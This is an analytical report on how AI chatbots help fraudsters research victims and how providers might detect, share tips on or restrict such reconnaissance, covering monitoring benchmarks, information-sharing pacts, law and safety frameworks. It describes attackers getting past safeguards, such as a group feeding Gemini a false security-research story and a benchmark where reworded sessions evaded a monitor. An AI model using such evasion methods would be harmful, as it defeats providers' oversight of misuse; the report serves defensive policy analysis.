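A question about who runs a finance department belongs near the bottom of the table, and the man asks only two questions. If attackers and salespeople ask such questions equally often, even a thousand of them would leave the probability that the user is an attacker at 0.01%. The method that Brown and colleagues tested in 2025 keeps a user's 30 most suspicious requests. This works if some of them are at least slightly more suspicious than what other people ask, but for someone who does only ordinary research, it would keep 30 ordinary questions.

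Having a person review the record doesn't necessarily solve this. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) surveyed people about requests whose wording gave no clue to their purpose. Only 13.7% were inclined to refuse the request related to fraud, and another 32.6% were neutral or unsure. Professional investigators would be more suspicious than the participants and would have more than one request to read, but they would still need to find something suspicious in the record.

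Targeting requests, such as asking which finance director is most likely to pay a stranger, would give a monitor stronger evidence. Scale may also help detection. In the two-month exercise, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, while a longer conversation by itself made little difference beyond the first few thousand words. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks it wasn't designed for, because people reused variants of them from different accounts. A team that researches hundreds of victims following a fixed pattern would repeat itself similarly. But a recruitment agency would too, so the monitor would need some other signal to tell them apart.

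The most promising signal may be a link to an account that the provider already distrusts. Suppose a new account pays with the same card as a banned one, and that 1 in 20 such accounts is malicious. Two independent signals that are each three times likelier in malicious accounts would then raise the probability from 5% to 32%. For an account without the link, the same two signals would raise the probability from 0.01% to only 0.09%. Investigators could reasonably read the first account but would never get to the second. The research questions are the same in both cases, so the card provides most of the evidence. The provider can find such links only by comparing its customers' accounts, which intrudes somewhat on their privacy, and a newcomer who acts alone has no such links.

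### The nearest thing to a test

None of these studies measures how well a monitor detects people who use a public AI service for research and then carry out the attack themselves. Another benchmark, *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), includes a similar scenario. It covers 26 types of attack on AI agents that organisations run for their own staff or customers. In one, the "Mosaic Attack", reconnaissance is the only stage. The attacker asks an agent many individually harmless questions over 20 to 200 sessions, and the answers together reveal things like the organisation's structure or internal network addresses.

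Azarafrooz ran three monitors on the same model. One that kept only the 50 most telling fragments did better than one that read every message at once. It caught 25 of all 26 attacks, compared with 23, and raised false alarms on 3 of 14 harmless scenarios that resembled attacks, compared with 7. In the first of two datasets, it caught the Mosaic Attack, which the monitor that read everything missed. A monitor can apparently miss a faint pattern among too many ordinary messages, even when they all fit into the model's memory.

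This is one scenario, so the difference between a hit and a miss could easily be luck. The attack was also less well hidden than its description suggests. The third monitor, which read each session separately, flagged all 26 attacks in that dataset, including this one, so at least one session must have looked suspicious on its own. That monitor also raised false alarms on 9 of the 14 look-alikes. In the second dataset, where a model had reworded the suspicious sessions to make them less conspicuous, it caught only 14 of the 26 attacks, while the monitor with 50 fragments caught 19.

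The scenario differs from the building firm's case in a more basic way. An organisation can set rules for what its own agent may tell each kind of user, and Azarafrooz gave every monitor the rules for the agent it was watching. Someone who pieces together an internal network breaks those rules, whatever he plans to do with the result. A public chatbot has no such rule against repeating a finance director's name from the firm's own website. The questions put to it also may not span 20 sessions.

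It is therefore still unclear whether a user's history would help identify malicious requests that look exactly like honest ones. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* describes this as a question researchers have yet to evaluate. A fair test would need the chat histories of people who did their research with AI and later committed fraud by other means, with each history cut off before the fraud. It would mix these with the histories of recruiters, salespeople and journalists who had looked up the same sort of people. AI companies hold the chats, but to label them they would have to know which customers later committed fraud.

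## What can be done when the AI provider sees only the preparation?

An AI company seldom learns by itself that a customer went on to commit fraud. The victim knows, and the bank that moved the money or the messaging service that carried the conversation may know too. If one of them tells the AI company whom to look for, the company's investigators no longer have to pick that customer out from millions of other users.

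### Tips from other companies

OpenAI began investigating the Poipet scam network after a tip from WhatsApp, and later shared signs of the network's activity with other companies and the authorities.

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, also supplied the lead for "No Bell", an influence operation in sub-Saharan Africa. OpenAI banned one ChatGPT account, probably based in Russia, whose user wrote articles and posts that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

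Some of the posts appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets, though a few of these Pages listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One Page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5". The ChatGPT user pasted in Russian instructions from a manager. The longer articles often carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no record of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database, and his photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

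Meta's tip was easy to follow up because investigators could match text on Facebook to text ChatGPT had written. The man who phoned the finance director leaves no such text, so a tip about him would have to include something he used for both the fraud and his chatbot account, such as an email address, a phone number or a payment card.

With a link like that, his two questions become useful evidence. Suppose half of the tips a provider receives identify the right customer. A customer named in one then has a 50% chance of being the thief before anyone reads his chats, compared with 0.01% for a customer picked at random in the earlier examples. Few innocent people ask about a firm's finance department in the same week the firm is robbed. The tip comes too late to prevent that theft, but it could help protect the next firm.

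### What companies agree to share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members have had a voluntary agreement to share information since March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the information must concern flaws in AI models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to break into or manipulate the models, or capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

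The man with the telephone fits none of these categories. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that safety teams receive information they can act on. It warns that vague mandates lead to "low-value noise", and a daily list of customers who had looked up finance directors would fit that description.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, but only in cybersecurity and biology.

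Even within that scope, companies have reasons not to share information. The Forum writes that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and that unclear law makes this worse. Rivals that exchange information must also comply with antitrust law.

A separate agreement covers fraud. Courington (2026), in *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*, lists eleven signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Match Group, and says they will share threat intelligence and coordinate their defences. SecurityWeek's *Google, Meta, Microsoft Among Signatories of Pact to Combat Scams* adds that the accord covers prevention, cooperation, resilience and public awareness. According to iPhone in Canada's *Google Signs Global Pact to Combat Online Scams* (2026), Nathaniel Gleicher, who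 leads Meta's work against fraud, said companies used to share information during particular investigations and the accord allows regular exchanges.

The signatories include the jeans maker Levi Strauss but no bank or telephone company, so the accord leaves out the two industries that handled the man's call and the payment. Anthropic isn't a signatory either. Some signatories may still exchange information with banks under other arrangements.

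American companies also rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives them an antitrust exemption for sharing data on cyber threats and keeps some of that data confidential (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap keeps the law's liability protections in force only until 11 December 2026, while banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

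Renewing the Act would help more with hacking cases than with fraud. The Act covers "malicious reconnaissance", but defines this as probing or monitoring a computer system to find its security weaknesses. Looking up who runs a finance department doesn't fit that definition, so a company that shared a record of it couldn't count on the Act's protection.

### Telling the police

OpenAI reports users to the police when their conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It doesn't require the user to have named a target, a method and a time. It explains this rule only in terms of violence, so a planned telephone fraud would presumably fall outside it.

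Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figures for arrests or charges and none from an earlier quarter for comparison. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't said whether the reports will include such figures.

Police can also ask the company for user data. Under a policy in force since January, OpenAI (2026) gives governments this data only in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. A detective investigating the building firm's loss would need legal process. He would also need to suspect that the thief had used ChatGPT, and nothing about the telephone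 call would suggest it.

The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia shows how hard these decisions are even when the conversations are alarming. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. Police allege that the suspect killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told Canada's AI minister that staff had seen no credible and imminent planning in the account, but that the company would report it under its current, looser criteria. She also said the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

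British Columbia and the local school board have sued OpenAI for not warning the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that no court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company. If the province wins, AI companies will have a stronger reason to report doubtful cases, at least where they fear violence.

### Is preparation a crime?

The police may have no crime to investigate if a user has only done research. In England and Wales, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" for an attempt, and the courts have applied this strictly. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher saw Geddes, a stranger, in the boys' toilets of a school, and the rucksack he discarded held a large knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed Geddes's conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil. Asking a chatbot two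 questions is much further from the theft than Geddes's actions were from false imprisonment.

The Fraud Act 2006 applies at an earlier stage, because it makes it a crime to possess any article for use in fraud, and "article" includes electronic data. A saved chatbot answer could in principle count, but prosecutors would have to prove that the man meant to use it for fraud.

American law more readily treats reconnaissance as an attempt. Many states follow the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that requires a "substantial step" towards the crime, and federal courts use a similar test. The Code's examples include searching for the intended victim and reconnoitring the place. But the step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose, and two questions that a salesman might ask don't do that. A prosecutor would therefore have the same difficulty as a filter, and would need evidence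 from outside the chat.

Groups are easier to prosecute than individuals because, in both countries, an agreement between two or more people to commit fraud can itself be a crime. A scam centre's research could therefore help prove a conspiracy before anyone loses money. This doesn't apply to the man with the telephone, who has made no such agreement.

An AI company can close an account for breaking its terms of use, even if the user hasn't committed a crime. When the user has only done research, this is usually the only sanction available, and the user can open another account or go to a competitor.

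### Checking who is asking

Companies can also ask users to prove who they are before giving them certain kinds of help. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) does this for security work that its safeguards would otherwise block.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work |
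| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Also proof of a testing record, background checks |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Also an in-depth review with the US government |

The programme suits cases like APT31, the Chinese group that told Gemini a made-up story about doing security research, because inventing a story in a chat is much easier than producing a company's certificates and a history of published work. An in-house testing team that applies for the Red Team tier must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

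Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the arrangement to the checks banks make on customers. Banks verify identities, learn what normal activity looks like and watch risky customers more closely.

This approach doesn't transfer well to research on people and firms. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, which a question about a finance director never triggers. A tester can show permission from a system's owner, but nobody owns the fact that someone runs a finance department, so nobody can give permission to look it up. There would also be far more applicants, since almost anyone may look up a company, and Anthropic already misses its two-week target for Red Team applications because of high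 demand.

Simple identity checks are easier to extend. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that this will deter some hackers and make activity easier to trace, but that people will object to showing ID for simple searches. Professional impostors may still get through. North Korean IT workers already pay people to attend interviews for them, and could presumably pay someone to take a selfie for the check.

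A verified name would be most useful after a fraud, when the AI provider could match a bank's tip to one of its own customers. But Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm who users are, "and not for any other purposes". Searching those names for a suspected thief would arguably break that promise.

### What monitoring costs honest researchers

Suspicion is most likely to fall on people whose work most resembles an attacker's, such as recruiters, a firm's own security staff, and journalists investigating who runs a suspected fraud ring and whom it does business with. In the earlier example, banning every account with any two of the three signals would have shut out about 41 honest customers for each attacker.

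A recruiter appealing a ban could send a letter from an employer, but a journalist might have to tell the AI provider who she was investigating.

Storing the records creates a further risk. A journalist's chat history may amount to a list of the people she is looking into, and a court can order the company to hand it over or a thief can steal it. Deleting it quickly would protect her, but would also make tips useless. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it announced that it would keep chats for five years if users let it train models on them and for 30 days if they didn't. A firm may take longer than 30 days to discover that it has paid a false supplier, and by then the chats could be gone.

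Some people may avoid legitimate research if they think someone is monitoring them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Chatbot users may fear a company less than Wikipedia readers feared their government, but a chatbot account records what a person asked in their own words, which reveals more than a page view.

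The providers reply that they limit the intrusion. OpenAI says its reviewers have restricted access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. O'Leary writes that the company tries to spot signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the "vast majority" who use its products responsibly. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations in its verification programme keep the retained data in cloud storage they control.

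Critics object that outsiders can't check these assurances. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, discusses two users whom Anthropic reported to American police within six weeks for threats of shootings. One later told a newspaper he had been joking, and the other told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa complains that Anthropic hasn't published who makes such decisions, how quickly or by what threshold, though he doesn't argue that it should have stayed silent.

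That complaint is stronger for research than for threats. A reviewer can judge an explicit threat by what it says, but mostly has to guess why someone is asking about a finance director. Reading ordinary research to find fraudsters would therefore intrude on many people and catch few attackers. Opening a single account is much easier to justify when a bank or another company has supplied evidence against its owner.

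### Protecting the target

Several ordinary precautions protect a possible victim equally well whether the attacker used a chatbot, a search engine or a telephone directory.

The building firm could have stopped the theft by confirming the payment through a second channel. When a supplier phones to ask for money or to change its bank details, the finance director hangs up and calls the number already in the firm's records. The caller may know her name, her spending limit and the supplier's latest invoice, but he doesn't control the supplier's telephone. British banks also help by comparing the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account and warning of a mismatch. Calling back is less reliable for new suppliers, whose details the firm doesn't already have, and it fails when staff skip the call because somebody claims to be in a hurry.

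Phishing-resistant login protects accounts in a similar way. A passkey or hardware key works only on the genuine website, so even if a well-researched email persuades a victim to visit a convincing copy, the victim has no password to give away. Anthropic will require this kind of login for all tiers of its verification programme from 15 December 2026. This kind of login doesn't protect against a caller who asks for a bank transfer, or someone posing as a consultant who offers a civil servant well-paid work.

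Firms could also publish less about their staff, though customers and job applicants use the same information. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, details of coworkers and shared projects helped phishing emails more than names and job titles did. A firm might therefore keep its finance director's name on its website but remove details of who works together and on which projects. Nobody has tested whether this reduces attacks, and employees may still describe their projects on LinkedIn.

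Warnings work best when they describe the approach a target is likely to meet. OpenAI's February report contrasts the fake consulting offers in Silver Lining Playbook with genuine recruitment, which usually involves slower screening, reasonable pay, an employer whose details can be checked and a link to a real job posting. A state official who knows these differences can be suspicious of an offer no matter who researched her. The FBI's warning about the fake law firms in False Witness also identified the people most at risk, particularly the elderly.

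An AI company could go further and warn the people a suspicious account had looked up. This would be reasonable when the company already knows that a hostile group is behind the account. If its only evidence is the account's research, most warnings would be false alarms, and some would alert the subject of a newspaper investigation that someone was looking into them.

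## How should threat models count help with preparation?

An AI company can't investigate everyone who looks up a firm, so it has to decide which kinds of help deserve the most attention. It bases that decision on a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, which steps they must take and which step holds them back. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the kill chain and the likely damage, and to look for bottlenecks where AI could help an attacker substantially.

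In the building firm's case, the attacker is one man with no technical skills who wants a payment. He has to find out who approves payments, learn enough to pass for a supplier, talk the finance director into paying and get hold of the money. The chatbot helped with the first two steps. Both were already easy, so its help probably changed little.

### The step that holds an attacker back

Suppose a gang of seven robs firms by telephone. Three members research a total of 100 firms a week, and the other four each phone ten firms a week. One call in ten succeeds, and the gang can receive at most six payments a week. The number of thefts a week is the smallest of s × R, s × C and P, where R is the number of firms researched, C the number phoned, s the share of calls that succeed and P the number of payments the gang can receive. Without AI, these are 10, 4 and 6, so the number of calls limits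 the gang to four thefts a week.

| What changes | Firms researched | Firms phoned | Calls that succeed | Thefts a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| AI makes research ten times faster | 1,000 | 40 | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| The same, and two researchers start phoning | 333 | 60 | 1 in 10 | 6 |
| AI also picks firms likelier to pay | 1,000 | 40 | 1 in 5 | 6 |

Faster research helps only if it frees people to make calls or makes each call more likely to succeed. The last row depends on AI being able to recognise firms that are more likely to pay, which none of the experiments tested. In the last two rows, receiving the money has become the limiting step, so further help with research or calls would not benefit the gang. A threat model therefore has to be updated when the attackers' limiting step changes.

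Someone who works alone benefits more directly, because he can use the time he saves to make more calls. If he needs 20 minutes to research each firm and two hours for the call and everything after it, eliminating the research lets him try about 17% more firms in the same time.

### Google DeepMind's version

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply this kind of analysis to hacking in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger is AI greatly reducing the time, money or skill needed for some stages of an attack where those requirements used to be high. Their examples are finding unknown software flaws, writing code to exploit them, and sophisticated social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker).

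Their method has four stages:

1. Assemble typical attacks. They drew on over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack, including phishing and malware.
2. Find the bottlenecks. They used Mandiant's records of real break-ins and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in past attacks.
3. Test models on the bottlenecks.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much cheaper a model would make each type of attack.

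Researchers have compared a set of typical attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Tracking the cost of the same attacks from one model to the next would show defenders where to spend their money.

One recorded attempt at reconnaissance was to make sense of a public database of an organisation's staff, which is much like asking who runs a finance department. Rodriguez and colleagues treat information gathering as one of four groups of bottleneck skills. That group includes mapping computer networks, which is usually much harder than finding a published name, so their classification doesn't necessarily contradict the view that research rarely holds attackers back.

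Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 hacking puzzles used to try out the method. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and similar skills, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. Those scores are now only of historical interest because current models are far stronger.

The choice of test is still a problem. In describing the third stage, Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how much time and skill a task takes with AI and without it, but they report how often the model solved a puzzle by itself within 30 steps. A model could fail every reconnaissance puzzle and still save a person 20 minutes per target. They conclude that AI has "significant potential" in reconnaissance, but the 11% figure is poor support for that. They also conclude that evaluations neglect reconnaissance, which is right and applies to their own test too.

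### Adding or multiplying

A limiting-step analysis shows which kinds of help matter in general. To rank particular attackers, Anthropic uses the 0-to-100 score behind its risk ratings. Guru and colleagues calculate this score by adding three parts: the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. Classical formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact.

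The choice between multiplying and averaging the parts of a threat score matters most when one part is zero. Suppose a known espionage group asks a model about engineers' salaries, and nobody has found a victim. If the group's profile scores 0.9, the model's contribution 0.3 and the impact 0, the product is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0 = 0, while the average is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.4. These values and the equal weights are invented and are not Anthropic's.

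When AI is used only for reconnaissance, the provider rarely sees any impact, so a score that multiplied by observed impact would put nearly all such cases at zero. Guru and colleagues want their detection systems to notice an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a dangerous exploit, even though there is no intent, and someone who deliberately builds working malware but hasn't been seen using it.

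Multiplication is still suitable for estimating how much harm to expect. The zero in the example really means that nobody knows the impact. If the company guessed 0.2 instead, the product would be 0.054, which is small but not zero. Anthropic's score is meant for deciding whom defenders should look at first, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

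The cost of adding is that weak cases also score.

| Account | Profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gang with known victims | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Espionage group asking about salaries | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Honest security tester | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Man asking about a finance director | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

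The honest tester, who is skilled and asks for attack code, gets the same average as the spies. An investigator who reads every account above 0.3 would have to read both, and there are probably many more testers than spies. Adding also doesn't help detect the man with the telephone. The spies score well above him mainly because the company already knows who they are, so the score can be no more reliable than the company's information about its customers.

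In Anthropic's data, preparation scores lower than work inside a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude to spread through a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, which gives such techniques the highest weights, according to Guru and colleagues.

### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

The largest AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to apply. These frameworks focus on disasters. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If the building firm lost $200,000, it would take a million such thefts to reach $200 billion.

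A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up. The framework gives two ways to do this: automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates anything. Help to people could still count if it removed a bottleneck, since the framework's wording is "including by automating". The biology threshold is much clearer, because it depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.

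The "Critical" level is also about automation. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. Reconnaissance does not appear in the definition of either level.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when it announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

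These tests go further than the capture-the-flag exercises (puzzles in which the solver hacks a system to find a hidden piece of text) that OpenAI had reported on earlier. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that its models' scores on one of those exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. The Astra tests link several steps, but each step involves breaking into software. The tests don't measure whether Astra helps a person choose better victims.

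Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closer to counting such help. Its cyber section covers models that assist in the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of an attack, which includes reconnaissance. A model reaches the threshold, whether or not it acts alone, if its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Helping an attacker look up a finance director would fall far short of that threshold.

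In the same version of the framework, published in April, Google added a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. So far there is one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one for AI that might undermine human control. Google says it may add others. A lower threshold for cyberattacks would be a sensible place to count help with preparation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic leaves other harms mainly to its Usage Policy, under which it banned the 832 accounts. The company therefore does act against hackers, but the scaling policy doesn't require it to test how much its models help them prepare.

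Influence operations fit these frameworks even less well. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and investigations. Harmful manipulation does appear among the risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal requirements. Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, but it concerns models that change the beliefs of people interacting with them. An operator who used Gemini to research critics and then harassed them himself would fall outside it.

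### The case for counting small contributions

Small time savings from individual chats can add up when many people make them. Suppose 10,000 fraudsters each research 100 people a year, and AI saves them 20 minutes per person. Together they save about 333,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 170 full-time fraudsters. If each fraudster cheats 20 people a year and they spend the saved time on more fraud, there would be about 3,400 more victims a year. But they were already cheating 200,000 people a year, so the increase is only 1.7%.

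Companies can easily overlook such a total because their frameworks let them consider what other models already offer. Google considers other models when it judges the risk that remains after its safeguards. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

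This reasoning is sound for one company but can fail for the industry. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally good at looking people up. Each can truthfully say that restricting its model would change almost nothing, because attackers would use the other four. If all five reason this way, none of them takes responsibility for the help their models collectively give attackers.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this question. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with competitors is a major reason for going ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. But the policy covers only catastrophic risks, so these rules don't apply to a model that helps with ordinary fraud.

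### The case against restricting them

Restrictions burden honest users even when they address a much greater danger than help with reconnaissance. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants, and warns that they may interrupt legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that limiting Astra's abilities will prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. That burden is reasonable for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but much harder to justify for one that repeats what is on a firm's website.

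If one company refuses to help attackers, they can also switch to a competitor's model or run a downloadable one on their own machines. Reconnaissance is especially easy to move to another model because it doesn't need the best one. GPT-4 could already infer personal details from Reddit comments in 2023, and the better downloadable models are now stronger than GPT-4 was then.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, says defenders have a limited "defender's window" in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. This is a good argument for restricting rare abilities, since a delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. The argument doesn't apply to looking people up, because anyone can already do that.

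A refusal achieves less when more attackers switch to another model. Suppose a company refuses a million requests about who does what in various firms, 100 of them malicious, and the attackers take 80 of those to another model. The company has stopped 20 malicious requests and refused 999,900 honest ones, or about 50,000 for each malicious one. If it instead refuses a million requests to pick the person most likely to pay a stranger, and one in ten is malicious, then at the same rate of switching it refuses 45 honest requests for each malicious one it stops. Refusing the second kind is far easier to defend, especially as the honest users can usually get what they need by asking in another way.

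The 80% figure is a guess. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but one determined team's behavior doesn't show how a lazy or unskilled fraudster would react. Some people would probably give up, since running a private model takes effort and a little knowledge. If others switched to one, the original company wouldn't have records of what they did there, so it would find nothing if a bank later sent it a tip.

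Companies can count a model's small contributions to attacks without refusing the requests behind them. They could measure how much their models help people prepare, publish the results and use signs of reconnaissance when deciding which accounts to review. They could also vary refusals by account, as OpenAI already does with Astra, which refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from customers the company considers higher risk. For reconnaissance, a company could answer a question about a finance department for nearly everyone but refuse it for an account that shares a payment card with a banned fraudster. Most honest users would still get answers, but so would a fraudster with a new account and card.
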